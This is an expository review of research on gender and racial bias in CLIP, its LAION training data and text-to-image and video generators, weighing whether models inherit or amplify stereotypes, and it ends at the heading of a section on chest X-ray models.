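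Suppose half of the people in a dataset are women, but women appear in 80% of the pictures captioned "nurse". Pictures of women are then captioned "nurse" 1.6 times as often as the average picture (0.8/0.5), and pictures of men 0.4 times as often (0.2/0.5). If two pictures differ only in the person's gender, an ideally trained model will give the woman's picture a score for "nurse" four times as high. CLIP models typically use a temperature of about 0.01, so a gap in cosine similarity of only 0.01 × ln 4, or about 0.014, produces this fourfold difference.

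Even a gap this small can determine the answer. A developer uses CLIP as a zero-shot classifier by writing a caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a photo of a doctor", and choosing the one closest to the image. The same rule amplified the bias in the cooking example.

### The people in LAION-400M

OpenAI has kept CLIP's training data private, so most research on the origins of CLIP's biases uses LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-caption pairs from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The captions are alt text, the descriptions that web pages attach to images. LAION's curators used an existing CLIP model to discard pairs whose image and caption didn't match well. The OpenCLIP project has released CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, so researchers can compare a model with its own training data.

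To make that comparison, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues labelled the people in the roughly 376 million LAION-400M images they could still download (*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, 2025). An object detector drew about 277 million boxes, one around each person it found. After the researchers dropped boxes too small to judge, 199,931,986 remained, in 107.5 million images.

There were too many people to label by hand, so Girrbach and colleagues used three existing models that accept both images and text to sort a sample of three million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". They kept 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed (for some of the "mixed" ones, only two of the three did) and trained a classifier on them. The classifier was right 97.2% of the time on boxes held back from training, and 95% and 90% on two other datasets. They built a classifier for seven categories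 of perceived race or ethnicity in a similar way.

Two people then checked 648 images. They found no case where the classifier mistook a man for a woman or the reverse, although it sometimes inferred a gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden. For race and ethnicity, agreement between the classifier and the annotators was 0.638, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two annotators agreed only slightly more, at 0.654. The race labels are therefore not very reliable, though about as reliable as a second person's opinion. The labels record how people look, not how they identify, and the gender labels allow only two genders.

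About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. About 28% showed White people, roughly four times the share that showed Black people, the next largest group. In more than half of the boxes, race or ethnicity was unclear. Only 17% of the images showed both men and women. Because a caption describes a whole image, this makes it easier for a model to associate the caption with one gender.

Girrbach and colleagues also searched the captions for 63 crime-related words and compared the people in the matching images with those in the full dataset. A change of +100% means that a group's share was twice as large in the matching images as in the full dataset.

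| Group | Change in share of images with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Captions with a negative tone followed a similar pattern, making up 33% of the non-neutral captions for men, 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people. These figures measure what people publish on the web, not who commits crimes. A picture captioned with a crime word might show a suspect, a victim, a police officer or an actor, and CLIP's training doesn't distinguish between them.

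### From captions to model bias

To see how much of the dataset's gender bias reaches the models, Girrbach and colleagues took 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and 356 broader terms. For each one, they found every caption containing the word, kept the images that showed only men or only women, and calculated the women's share. They then measured CLIP's bias for the same category *c*:

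*d*(*c*) = [mean of cos(*x*, *c*) over images of women − mean of cos(*y*, *c*) over images of men] / [standard deviation of cos(*w*, *c*) over all of these images]

A positive score means CLIP places the word closer to women than to men, and a negative score means the opposite. Dividing by the standard deviation is necessary because the raw differences are tiny, as in the nurse example.

A straight line fitted to model bias against data bias accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between categories (an R² of 0.57 to 0.71), depending on which of three sets of test images was used. The fit was best with images from LAION-400M itself. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models but was weaker for the broader terms, many of which often describe things other than people.

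The results for Stable Diffusion were similar. Girrbach and colleagues used two early versions to generate pictures for each category, kept those showing exactly one person of clear gender, and calculated the share of women. R² was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other.

The models generally associate a word with men if it appears mostly with men in the data. This pattern holds across thousands of categories, which is good evidence that the models inherit gender bias from the data.

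The 30 to 40% of variance that the linear fit leaves unexplained isn't a measure of amplification. Some of it may be label noise, and some probably comes from indirect co-occurrence. For example, a word that rarely appears with people might pick up a male association from words that appear with both it and men. Fitting curves instead of lines raised R² by only one to three points, so curved relationships account for little of it.

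The part of the model's bias that the line explains can also include amplification. Suppose a generator doubled every skew, so that a category with 60% women in the data came out at 70% and one with 45% came out at 40%. Every point would lie exactly on a line, and R² would be 1. To detect amplification, a researcher has to compare the size of the model's skew with the size of the skew in the data, not only check how predictable the model's skew is. This comparison is impossible with *d*(*c*), which is measured in standard deviations, while the data bias is a percentage. Researchers have made the comparison between Stable Diffusion's generated images and training images, where both quantities are shares of women.

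The fit is also only a correlation, because Girrbach and colleagues didn't retrain any model on altered data. Counts from LAION-400M predicted bias in Stable Diffusion models about as well as in CLIP, even though the Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a much larger collection. The two collections are probably alike, as Girrbach and colleagues assume. But if any large sample of the web would predict the bias equally well, the fit doesn't show that the bias came from one particular dataset.

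The same analysis for race and ethnicity was inconclusive because too few of the categories appeared often enough with people who weren't white. The figures for crime words show a strong racial skew in the data, but the study doesn't establish how much of it CLIP inherits.

### More data

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a larger sample of web data would dilute stereotypes. It compared OpenCLIP models of the same design trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B, which has about two billion image-text pairs. The test images were standardised portraits of 597 people who wore identical grey T-shirts and had chosen their own race and gender labels. Each model matched each portrait with one of eight captions. One was "a photo of a human being", and the others used labels such as "animal", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

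The table shows the percentage of men each model labelled "criminal" for the smaller dataset (before the arrow) and the larger one (after it). ViT-L/14 has about 428 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the other two models have about 150 million each.

| Model | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89 → 49 | 84 → 38 | 63 → 27 | 42 → 10 |
| ViT-B/32 | 99 → 80 | 98 → 51 | 89 → 33 | 89 → 10 |
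| ViT-L/14 | 12 → 77 | 2 → 71 | 8 → 61 | 0 → 29 |

With more training data, the largest model used the label "criminal" much more often and the smaller ones used it less. But in ViT-B/32, one of the smaller models, the gap between Black and white men grew from 10 percentage points to 46, even though it called fewer men in every group criminals. A developer who tracked only the total number of offensive labels would have missed the widening gap.

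The exact percentages are not very reliable. Birhane and colleagues warn that these models are so brittle that replacing "human being" with a synonym could reverse a result. The training runs may also have differed in batch size and length, and the LAION-2B curators accepted looser matches between image and caption. The experiment still refutes the idea that more web data reliably reduces bias.

### Data source

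*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compares how model size, data size and data source affect bias. It tests OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP, which have the same training objective but different training data. The test images come from FairFace, a set of cropped portraits, and PATA, which shows people in scenes such as offices.

Their main measure, skew, is the larger relative difference between two groups. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminal, the skew is 0.5, because the label is 50% more common in the first group. These are the gender skews for crime-related labels:

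| Training data | FairFace, small model | FairFace, large model | PATA, small model | PATA, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 1.19 | 0.23 | 1.09 | 0.20 |
| LAION-400M | 0.45 | 2.18 | 1.86 | 3.10 |
| LAION-2B | 1.07 | 2.65 | 1.98 | 1.24 |

Larger models had less skew when trained on OpenAI's data and usually more when trained on LAION's. Among the large models trained on 400 million pairs, the skew with LAION's data was about 9 times as high as with OpenAI's on FairFace and 15 times as high on PATA. Training on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M raised the skew in three of the four comparisons.

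The LAION models had higher gender skew than OpenAI models of the same size in 8 of 12 comparisons across all types of label, while the racial comparisons split almost evenly. These results don't support the paper's abstract, which describes LAION as better for gender and worse for race. Skew is unstable when a label is rare. The large LAION-400M model assigned crime labels to only 3% of the FairFace portraits, compared with 13% for OpenAI's large model, but its errors were distributed much less evenly between men and women.

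The source of the data also affects whether a debiasing method works. Al Sahili and colleagues tested Bias Prompts, a method that removes the directions associated with gender and race from CLIP's text embeddings without retraining. On FairFace, it cut the gender skew of OpenAI's small model from 1.19 to 0.11 but raised that of the large model from 0.23 to 1.09. It also made the small model apply crime labels to 28% of the portraits instead of 8%, although the labels were spread more fairly between men and women.

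*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025), the comparison of 131 CLIP models mentioned earlier, found that the choice of dataset was the strongest predictor of bias and that the model's architecture made little difference. It measured whether each model placed one group closer than another to pleasant words and images, using a score built like *d*(*c*). Models trained on datasets that developers had filtered with a neural network to improve accuracy tended to have higher scores.

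Ghate and colleagues also found that more accurate models often had higher bias scores, but their tests include harmless associations. The test with the strongest correlation with accuracy (0.78) measured the association of musical instruments, rather than weapons, with pleasantness, which a good model should learn. On gender, the more accurate models tended to move away from the usual human association of women with pleasantness and towards a preference for men. The researchers didn't measure the skew in the datasets, so their results can't distinguish inherited bias from amplified bias.

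Captions in other languages are another possible source of variety. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) tested three multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages. Even with English captions, all three had much larger racial skews than English-only models for traits such as trustworthiness. On FairFace, their skews ranged from 2.24 to 4.49, compared with at most 0.37 for the English-only models. NLLB-CLIP had the highest score. Its developers left CLIP's image encoder unchanged and gave it a new text encoder, so the added skew must have come from the text side.

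The multilingual paper's own numbers contradict its further conclusion that every model had more gender bias than its English-only counterpart. The text gives NLLB-CLIP a gender skew of 2.58 for crime labels, but in the full results 2.58 is the model's racial skew. Its gender skew is 0.07, lower than any English-only model's in the comparison. Inconsistencies like this make the paper's finer comparisons between languages weak evidence.

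### Model size

The largest study of scale tested how well models resist spurious correlations, and most of its evidence concerns cars. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, evaluated 194 public models, with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, on three tests:

- ImageNet measures general accuracy at recognising objects.
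- CelebA asks whether a celebrity has blonde hair. Blonde men are rare in the data, so models often do worst on them.
- UrbanCars asks whether a car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup truck. Its creators pasted each car onto a city or country background and added an object such as a traffic light or a cow, so both cues can point to the wrong answer.

For CelebA and UrbanCars, the score is worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on whichever combination of answer and cues it handles worst.

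Across all 194 models, model size had a correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy, 0.48 with the CelebA score and 0.05 with the UrbanCars score. Large models often have better training data too, so Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only model size changed. Using a larger model raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on average and lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 4.2 points.

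The results behind the average fall on UrbanCars vary widely. Worst-group accuracy rose in 12 of the comparisons and fell in 13. In one family of models it dropped from 82% to 34% after a single increase in size, while in another the largest model did better than the smallest. The safer conclusion is that size has no dependable effect on this problem. On ImageNet, by contrast, accuracy rose in 25 of the 26 comparisons.

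On UrbanCars, larger models tended to be more accurate when the background and the added object both matched the car (a correlation of 0.52 between model size and accuracy). When both conflicted with the car, the correlation fell to 0.16. Extra capacity seems to help a model use context, which improves accuracy only when the context points to the right answer.

The amount of training data predicted the UrbanCars score better, with a correlation of 0.41. Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful selection of the data. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 79% on UrbanCars, while models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size averaged 54%. Curation may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups of models also differed in other ways. Models trained on DFN-2B, another curated dataset of about the same size, averaged 62.8%, hardly better than the 62.2% for those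 trained on the loosely filtered LAION-2B.

These results are compatible with Ghate and colleagues' finding that filtered data is often associated with more social bias. A filter that keeps only images with accurate captions could help a model tell a pickup truck from its background without removing stereotyped pictures of people, and could even increase their share of the data.

### Rebalancing the data

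In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how changing the training data affects CLIP's bias. They trained more than 150 models at Google DeepMind on original or rebalanced image-caption pairs from Google's WebLI dataset.

They distinguished two kinds of skew. Representation bias means that one group appears more often than it should overall, and association bias means that something, such as an occupation, appears more often with one group than with another. Their algorithm gives each image-caption pair a weight *q* between 0 and 1, which sets its chance of staying in the dataset, and chooses the weights to keep two averages close to zero:

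representation: average of *q* × (*s* − π)

association: average of *q* × (*s* − π) × *y*

Here *s* is 1 if the pair involves a given group, such as women, and 0 if it doesn't, π is the group's intended share of the data, and *y* is 1 if the pair involves a given occupation. If both averages are zero, the group has that share and no link with the occupation. Meeting these conditions required removing about 10% of the data.

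To test for representation bias, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had CLIP models choose between "man" and "woman" for ordinary ImageNet pictures, few of which show people. A model with no default gender should favour neither. Training on more of the original data did little to remove the models' preference, but balanced data reduced it, even when used only in the last 10% of training. This fits Girrbach and colleagues' suggestion that CLIP treats men as the default because its training data contains more of them.

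Associations between gender and occupation were slower to change. They grew stronger the longer a model trained on the original data, and weakened gradually as balanced data made up more of the training, whether it came first or last. A short round of fine-tuning on balanced data can therefore correct a model's tendency to default to one gender more easily than its stereotypes about jobs. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing the data from the start.

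Balancing occupations alone might also miss indirect links. CLIP could associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears with men elsewhere in the data. The researchers therefore also tried removing the link between gender and a list of related objects. This further reduced representation bias but left association bias worse than when they balanced only occupations, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once.

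Their largest experiment used SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP but has a different loss, and ten billion training examples that they had filtered for quality. They gave the model a random picture of a man and a random picture of a woman and had it choose which one showed, for example, a nurse. The table gives the largest gap for any occupation, in percentage points, between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

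| Test images | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

Balancing removed between 12% and 28% of the worst gap. On FairFace, the model chose the favoured gender about 65 times in 100, down from about 69. The improvement was modest, but ImageNet accuracy also rose, from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the model got better at finding the right caption for a picture. In earlier runs with less filtering, balancing had made caption matching worse because it removed many of the pictures of people that such tests rely on.

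Since the bias fell when the researchers changed the data, the models must have inherited at least part of it. Some of the remaining bias is probably inherited too, even though the labels in the balanced data have little or no link between gender and occupation. Software inferred those labels and will have made mistakes, and the model can still learn from clothing, settings and other cues that the labels leave out, like the hairnets in the earlier example. Simple subtraction, which would count nearly all of the remaining bias as amplification, would therefore probably overstate how much the model adds.

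Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing the data helps but is "insufficient", and suggest combining it with corrections during and after training. No other group appears to have published a replication, which would require training large models from scratch on both the balanced and unbalanced versions of a dataset. Girrbach and colleagues' annotations would make this possible for LAION-400M, although the gender and race labels are available only on request.

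## Whether text-to-image generators amplify occupational stereotypes

Stable Diffusion and similar generators start with random noise and remove it in steps, guided by an embedding of the user's prompt. A prompt such as "a photo of an engineer" doesn't specify gender or race, so the generator has to supply both. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP to make the embedding, and CLIP links many occupations with men or with women. Audits found that the people in generated pictures often fit occupational stereotypes more closely than real workers do. The generator might be exaggerating stereotypes in its training data, or the data might already have been that skewed.

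### The first audits

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations. They then used CLIP to assign each face the gender and race of the group of real portraits it most resembled. By this measure, every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant was female, and 99% of the software developers were white, compared with 56% in US labour statistics. CLIP's own stereotypes could have affected the sorting, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

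Despite the paper's title, comparing generated images with the workforce can't establish that a model amplifies stereotypes, because its training images may have been just as skewed. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism and adds that the source of the skew affects whether developers should change the data or the model.

In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues tested two versions of Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 on 146 occupations. For reference, they took 2,040 pictures generated from prompts that named a gender or ethnicity and grouped them into 24 clusters of similar images. They then counted how many pictures of workers fell into clusters associated with the word "woman" and compared the result with US labour statistics. The table divides the occupations into fifths by women's share of the workforce. All figures are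 percentages.

| Occupations | Women in US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Most women | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

The generators drew too few women in almost every job. If they had exaggerated stereotypes in both directions, they would have drawn too many women in the female-dominated jobs. In the jobs with the most women, DALL-E 2 was closer to an even split than the real workforce. This looks more like a general tendency to draw men than an exaggeration of each job's stereotype, although the clusters are only a rough guide to how a viewer would see each picture.

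### Comparing generated images with training images

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion with its own training data. They could do this because versions 1.4 and 1.5 learned from the public LAION-5B collection. They chose 62 occupations, from engineer to dietitian, and put each one into four prompts:

- "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]"
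- "A portrait photo of a/an [occupation]"
- "A photo of a/an [occupation] smiling"
- "A photo of a/an [occupation] at work"

For each occupation and prompt, they generated 500 images, or 124,000 for each version of the model. They also took a random sample of 500 training images for each occupation whose captions contained its name. They kept only images with a single face for which CLIP could predict a gender with at least 90% confidence. Amplification for an occupation is

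*A* = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated images and *T* is the percentage in the training images. A positive score means the generated images are further from an even split. Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations that leaned towards one gender in the training images and towards the other in the generated ones, so their average misses some of the largest shifts towards men.

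Women make up 25% of the engineers in the training images but 10% of the generated engineers. Amplification is the generated share's distance from 50% minus the training share's distance from 50%: |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 15 percentage points.

However, women make up 40% of the engineers in training images whose captions mention gender, and 10% in those whose captions don't. The prompts don't mention gender either, so the second group is the better comparison, and amplification falls to |10 − 50| − |10 − 50| = 0.

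Captions that don't mention gender can make an occupation look more skewed than it is in the full dataset, because people are more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mention gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Suppose a dataset has 500 pictures of mechanics, 100 of them women. Removing the captions that mention gender would leave 32 women and 280 men, so women's share would fall from 20% to about 10%. A model that had learned the data perfectly would then draw a woman about 10% of the time when given the prompt "a mechanic", which doesn't mention gender either. The drop from 20% to 10% would come from the way people write captions, not from the model.

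Captions also differ from the prompts in other ways. For example, many captions containing "president" refer to the president of a company or a club, but Stable Diffusion tends to depict a national leader, often an American one, when given the word without context. Seshadri and colleagues therefore tried another comparison, using the 500 captions for each occupation whose text embeddings were closest to the prompt's. The table gives the average amplification in percentage points for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

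| Training images used for comparison | All four prompts | "A photo of the face of" | "A portrait photo of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any caption with the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Closest captions without gender words | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared when the captions resembled the prompts. In version 1.5, amplification fell similarly, from 12.07 points to 3.59. The remaining amplification was too small to distinguish from zero for the "face" and "smiling" prompts, but not for the other two. The wording of a prompt can also reverse the gender skew. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

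Finally, Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as prompts and generated ten images from each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points, partly because many of the captions specify a gender, which the model drew correctly 98% of the time. Captions without gender words are more informative. For these, amplification was 2.05 points, which was 84% lower than the original estimate but still statistically different from zero.

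There is good evidence that most of the original 12.57 points came from a mismatched comparison. This explanation also fits Girrbach and colleagues' finding that gender skew in LAION-400M predicts the skew in Stable Diffusion's images fairly well. The last few points could be real amplification, or they could come from differences between captions and prompts that the researchers didn't remove.

### What the sampling settings add

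One possible source of real amplification is guidance, a setting that makes a generator follow its prompt more closely. At each step, the model estimates how to change the noisy image, once with the prompt and once without it. It then exaggerates the difference:

guided change = change with prompt + *w* × (change with prompt − change without prompt)

If men are more common among pictures of lawyers than among pictures in general, guidance will push generated pictures of lawyers towards men. As a simplified example, suppose women make up 50% of the people in a dataset and 30% of the people in one occupation. If guidance multiplied each gender's share by how over-represented it was in the occupation, as the formula roughly implies when *w* = 1, women would get a weight of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and men 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98. Women's share of the generated images would then be about 16%. Real generators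 follow this calculation only approximately.

Roos and colleagues trained models on deliberately skewed data, including digits on coloured backgrounds and faces in which most of the young people were women and most of the old people were men. They then varied guidance and other settings without retraining the models. The generated images became more skewed as guidance got stronger. They were less skewed than the training data with weak guidance and few steps, but more skewed with strong guidance. Increasing the number of steps could also turn a reduction in skew into amplification.

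Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portraits of lawyers. Depending on the number of steps, between 94.9% and 98.7% of the portraits matched the stereotype that lawyers are men. The skew kept growing with more steps well after image quality stopped improving, so a developer could reduce it by using fewer steps, with little loss of image quality. The experiment shows that the number of steps affects the skew. It doesn't show which step counts make the skew larger than in the training data, because Roos and colleagues didn't estimate the share of men among lawyers in that data.

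### What users see

Most people don't write prompts that read like web captions. In the example above, someone who asks for an engineer will see women 10% of the time, even though women appear in 25% of the training pictures of engineers. That user sees the same skew whether it comes from the captions or the model.

This is a good objection to using Seshadri and colleagues' result to defend the generator, but it doesn't undermine their explanation of the cause. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the problem is that captions mention gender unevenly, developers can rewrite them to look more like real prompts, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest, but this won't remove amplification caused by strong guidance.

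A generator could do harm without amplifying the stereotypes in its training data, since advertisers, teachers and publishers can use its pictures in large numbers, and some of those pictures may end up in the training data of later models. Bianchi and colleagues cite psychological research that links repeated exposure to stereotyped images with discrimination, but they didn't test how generated images affect viewers.

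In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested how attractive AI-generated faces affect hiring judgments. They asked 570 US adults to rate applicants for a customer service job. People who had seen applicants with these faces rated a later set of applicants, shown in photographs of real people, as less hireable and trustworthy, and recommended fewer of them for interview. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The experiment is evidence that generated faces can change how people judge real candidates, but it did not test whether pictures of male engineers make employers less likely to hire women.

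Asking a generator for the opposite of a stereotype doesn't always work. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,831 sets of three prompts, one neutral, one asking for the stereotype and one asking for its opposite. Qwen-Image, a recent generator from Alibaba, followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite in sets where the neutral prompt always produced the stereotype. It drew a man every time they asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation". These are hard cases, because Dai and colleagues had kept only scenes in which Qwen-Image's default leaned towards a stereotype. In a small test of video generators, *FAIRT2V* (2026) found that explicit requests for a gender worked consistently for CEOs, doctors, nurses and teachers.

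### Recent image and video generators

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested commercial generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4. Each model generated one image for each of 75 jobs. The table gives the percentage of men in the images from all the models combined.

| Type of job | US workforce | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
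| Stereotypically male | 81.1 | 93.0 |
| No strong stereotype | 49.8 | 68.3 |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0 | 22.5 |

The pictures amplified occupational stereotypes relative to labour data only in the male-dominated jobs, although Contreras describes the overall result as amplification. In the female-dominated jobs, men were slightly more common in the pictures than in the workforce, so the stereotype was weaker. The pictures differed most from the workforce in jobs without a strong stereotype. As with Luccioni and colleagues' results, much of the skew looks like a general tendency to draw men.

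The share of men ranged from 46.7% for Runway's Gen-4 to 73.3% for Recraft V3. With only about 75 pictures per model, small differences between models mean little. Contreras also works for Aymara, the company whose software wrote the prompts and scored the pictures, although a human rater agreed with the software's scores on 96% of a sample.

Newer models are not reliably less skewed. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion with US labour statistics, using 100 pictures for each occupation. On average, women's share of the pictures was lower than in the labour statistics by 27.1 percentage points in version 1.5, 27.6 in version 2.1, 31.2 in SDXL and 20.4 in version 3 Medium. In every version, at least 97% of the programmers pictured were men.

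The paper calls these differences "amplification gaps", and they were largest in female-dominated occupations, at 26 to 46 points. But a generator can have a large gap without showing any gender stereotype. If 90% of the people in a job are women and only 50% of the people the generator draws are, the gap is 40 points. *BiasIG* (2026), which tested eight open models, reached a different conclusion about SDXL, finding that it and other models released after version 1.5 were fairly balanced by sex but not by race. The two audits used different prompts and scoring methods, so their results aren't directly comparable.

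The skew also depends on how many people are in the picture. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) tested GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 on prompts about software engineers. In pictures of teams, GPT Image 2 showed no significant skew toward men, and Imagen 4's skew was much smaller than in its pictures of one person. Teams also usually had a mix of skin tones. An audit that uses only portraits could therefore overstate the skew in other kinds of picture.

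Some models have strong gender and race defaults even when the prompt names no occupation. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 pictures from four phrases such as "a person" and "someone". Software classified 70.6% of the people in GPT Image 1.5's pictures as men, but 93.7% of those in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's pictures as women. It classified about 96% of both models' people as white. GPT Image 1.5's gender default varied with the phrase, from 99.2% men for "a human being" to 72.5% women for "someone". Auditors of occupational stereotypes should therefore also test prompts that name no job, since otherwise they may mistake a general default for a stereotype about the job.

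Video generators have similar skews. For *OpenAI's Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025), WIRED tried 250 prompts on OpenAI's video generator. According to the AI Incident Database's summary of the investigation, Sora tended to depict CEOs and professors as men, and flight attendants and childcare workers as women. In *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025), every secretary Sora generated was a woman. *FAIRT2V* traces much of the bias in video generators to CLIP's text embeddings, which the generator reuses at every step. However, it compared those embeddings with generated videos for only four occupations, which is limited evidence that the text encoder is the main source.

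### Developers' attempts to correct the skew

Developers have tried to fix these problems since at least 2022, but some changes have made them worse. Luccioni and colleagues report that OpenAI found that filtering explicit pictures out of DALL-E 2's training data increased its bias, so the company had to add further corrections. In July 2022 it announced a technique to make the people in DALL-E 2's pictures more diverse. Many outsiders suspected that the system was adding words to users' prompts.

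Early reports conflict on how well OpenAI's corrections to DALL-E worked. Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL-E's pictures of workers had a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features. Other stereotypes remained. When the researchers asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, the picture showed her listening to someone else. Luccioni and colleagues, who used DALL-E 2 through its programming interface, found fewer women in its pictures than in those of either version of Stable Diffusion. They couldn't tell whether the interface applied the same corrections as OpenAI's public website, or whether the model stayed the same from day to day.

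A correction can also go too far. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that two versions of Stable Diffusion favoured men in pictures of workers, while DALL-E 3 favoured women. In one set of examples, all of DALL-E 3's data scientists were women. Hammad and Sowah noticed that OpenAI changed their prompts before generating the pictures, which may explain the reversal. Gemini's strong preference for women in Balestrio's audit might also come from a correction, but Balestrio couldn't identify the cause without access to the training data or the later tuning.

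The effect of rewriting prompts is easier to see when researchers do it themselves. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) had several language models add details to prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The share of people of colour in the images rose from 25.4% to about 55% with most of the language models. That could be a correction or an over-correction, depending on whether the target is an equal split, a particular country's population or the workforce in each job. The method failed when the language model didn't predict which stereotype the image generator would produce. For example, Stable Diffusion usually drew "an emotional person" as a woman, and the rewritten prompts varied age and ethnicity but did little to vary gender.

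Language models can add bias as well as remove it. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four image generators that use a language model to interpret prompts with four that don't. Those with a language model followed prompts more accurately but had larger demographic skews. Part of the cause was the system prompt, the hidden instructions that tell the language model how to interpret the user's request. Removing it weakened the gender associations in the embeddings of neutral prompts.

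Park and colleagues then had the language model look for likely stereotypes in each request and write new instructions to avoid them, while keeping any gender or ethnicity that the user had specified. This reduced the skew at every level of prompt detail. Qwen-Image's score on a standard test of how well it follows prompts fell only slightly, from 0.877 to 0.874, and generation took about 5% longer. Dai and colleagues' results suggest that such methods depend heavily on finding the right stereotype. Their best corrections improved a combined score for bias and accuracy by up to 9.5 points when the researchers supplied the relevant stereotype, but by at most 2.9 when the system had to find it in a database.

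### Where amplification can't be tested

To measure amplification in a current commercial generator, researchers would need its training images and captions, including any data from later tuning. They would also need the prompt the generator receives after any hidden rewriting. OpenAI and Google haven't published this information for GPT Image, Sora or Gemini's image models. Outsiders can measure how far the pictures differ from the workforce, but not how much of that difference the model added and how much was already in its training data. Access to a model's weights isn't enough unless the developer also releases the data.

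Recent audits still rely on outside statistics. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares images from three generators with US Census data on occupations, surnames and places. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) uses the 2024 demographics of occupations and of winners of major prizes such as the Nobels.

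Even Stable Diffusion 1.4 can be only partly tested this way. Its training images and captions are public, but its text encoder is OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is not. If CLIP associates engineers with men more strongly than LAION does, some of Stable Diffusion's apparent amplification may come from a dataset that Seshadri and colleagues couldn't examine.

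## Race and sex differences in chest X-ray models

Outsiders can examine chest X-ray models more closely than commercial image generators, because hospitals have released large collections of X-rays with diagnoses and, in some cases, each patient's age, sex and race. Studies of these models have found many performance gaps between groups. The gaps could come from the pretraining data, the labels, real differences between patients, or the step that turns the model's score into a diagnosis, and each source needs a different remedy.

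### Missed disease and the recognition of race

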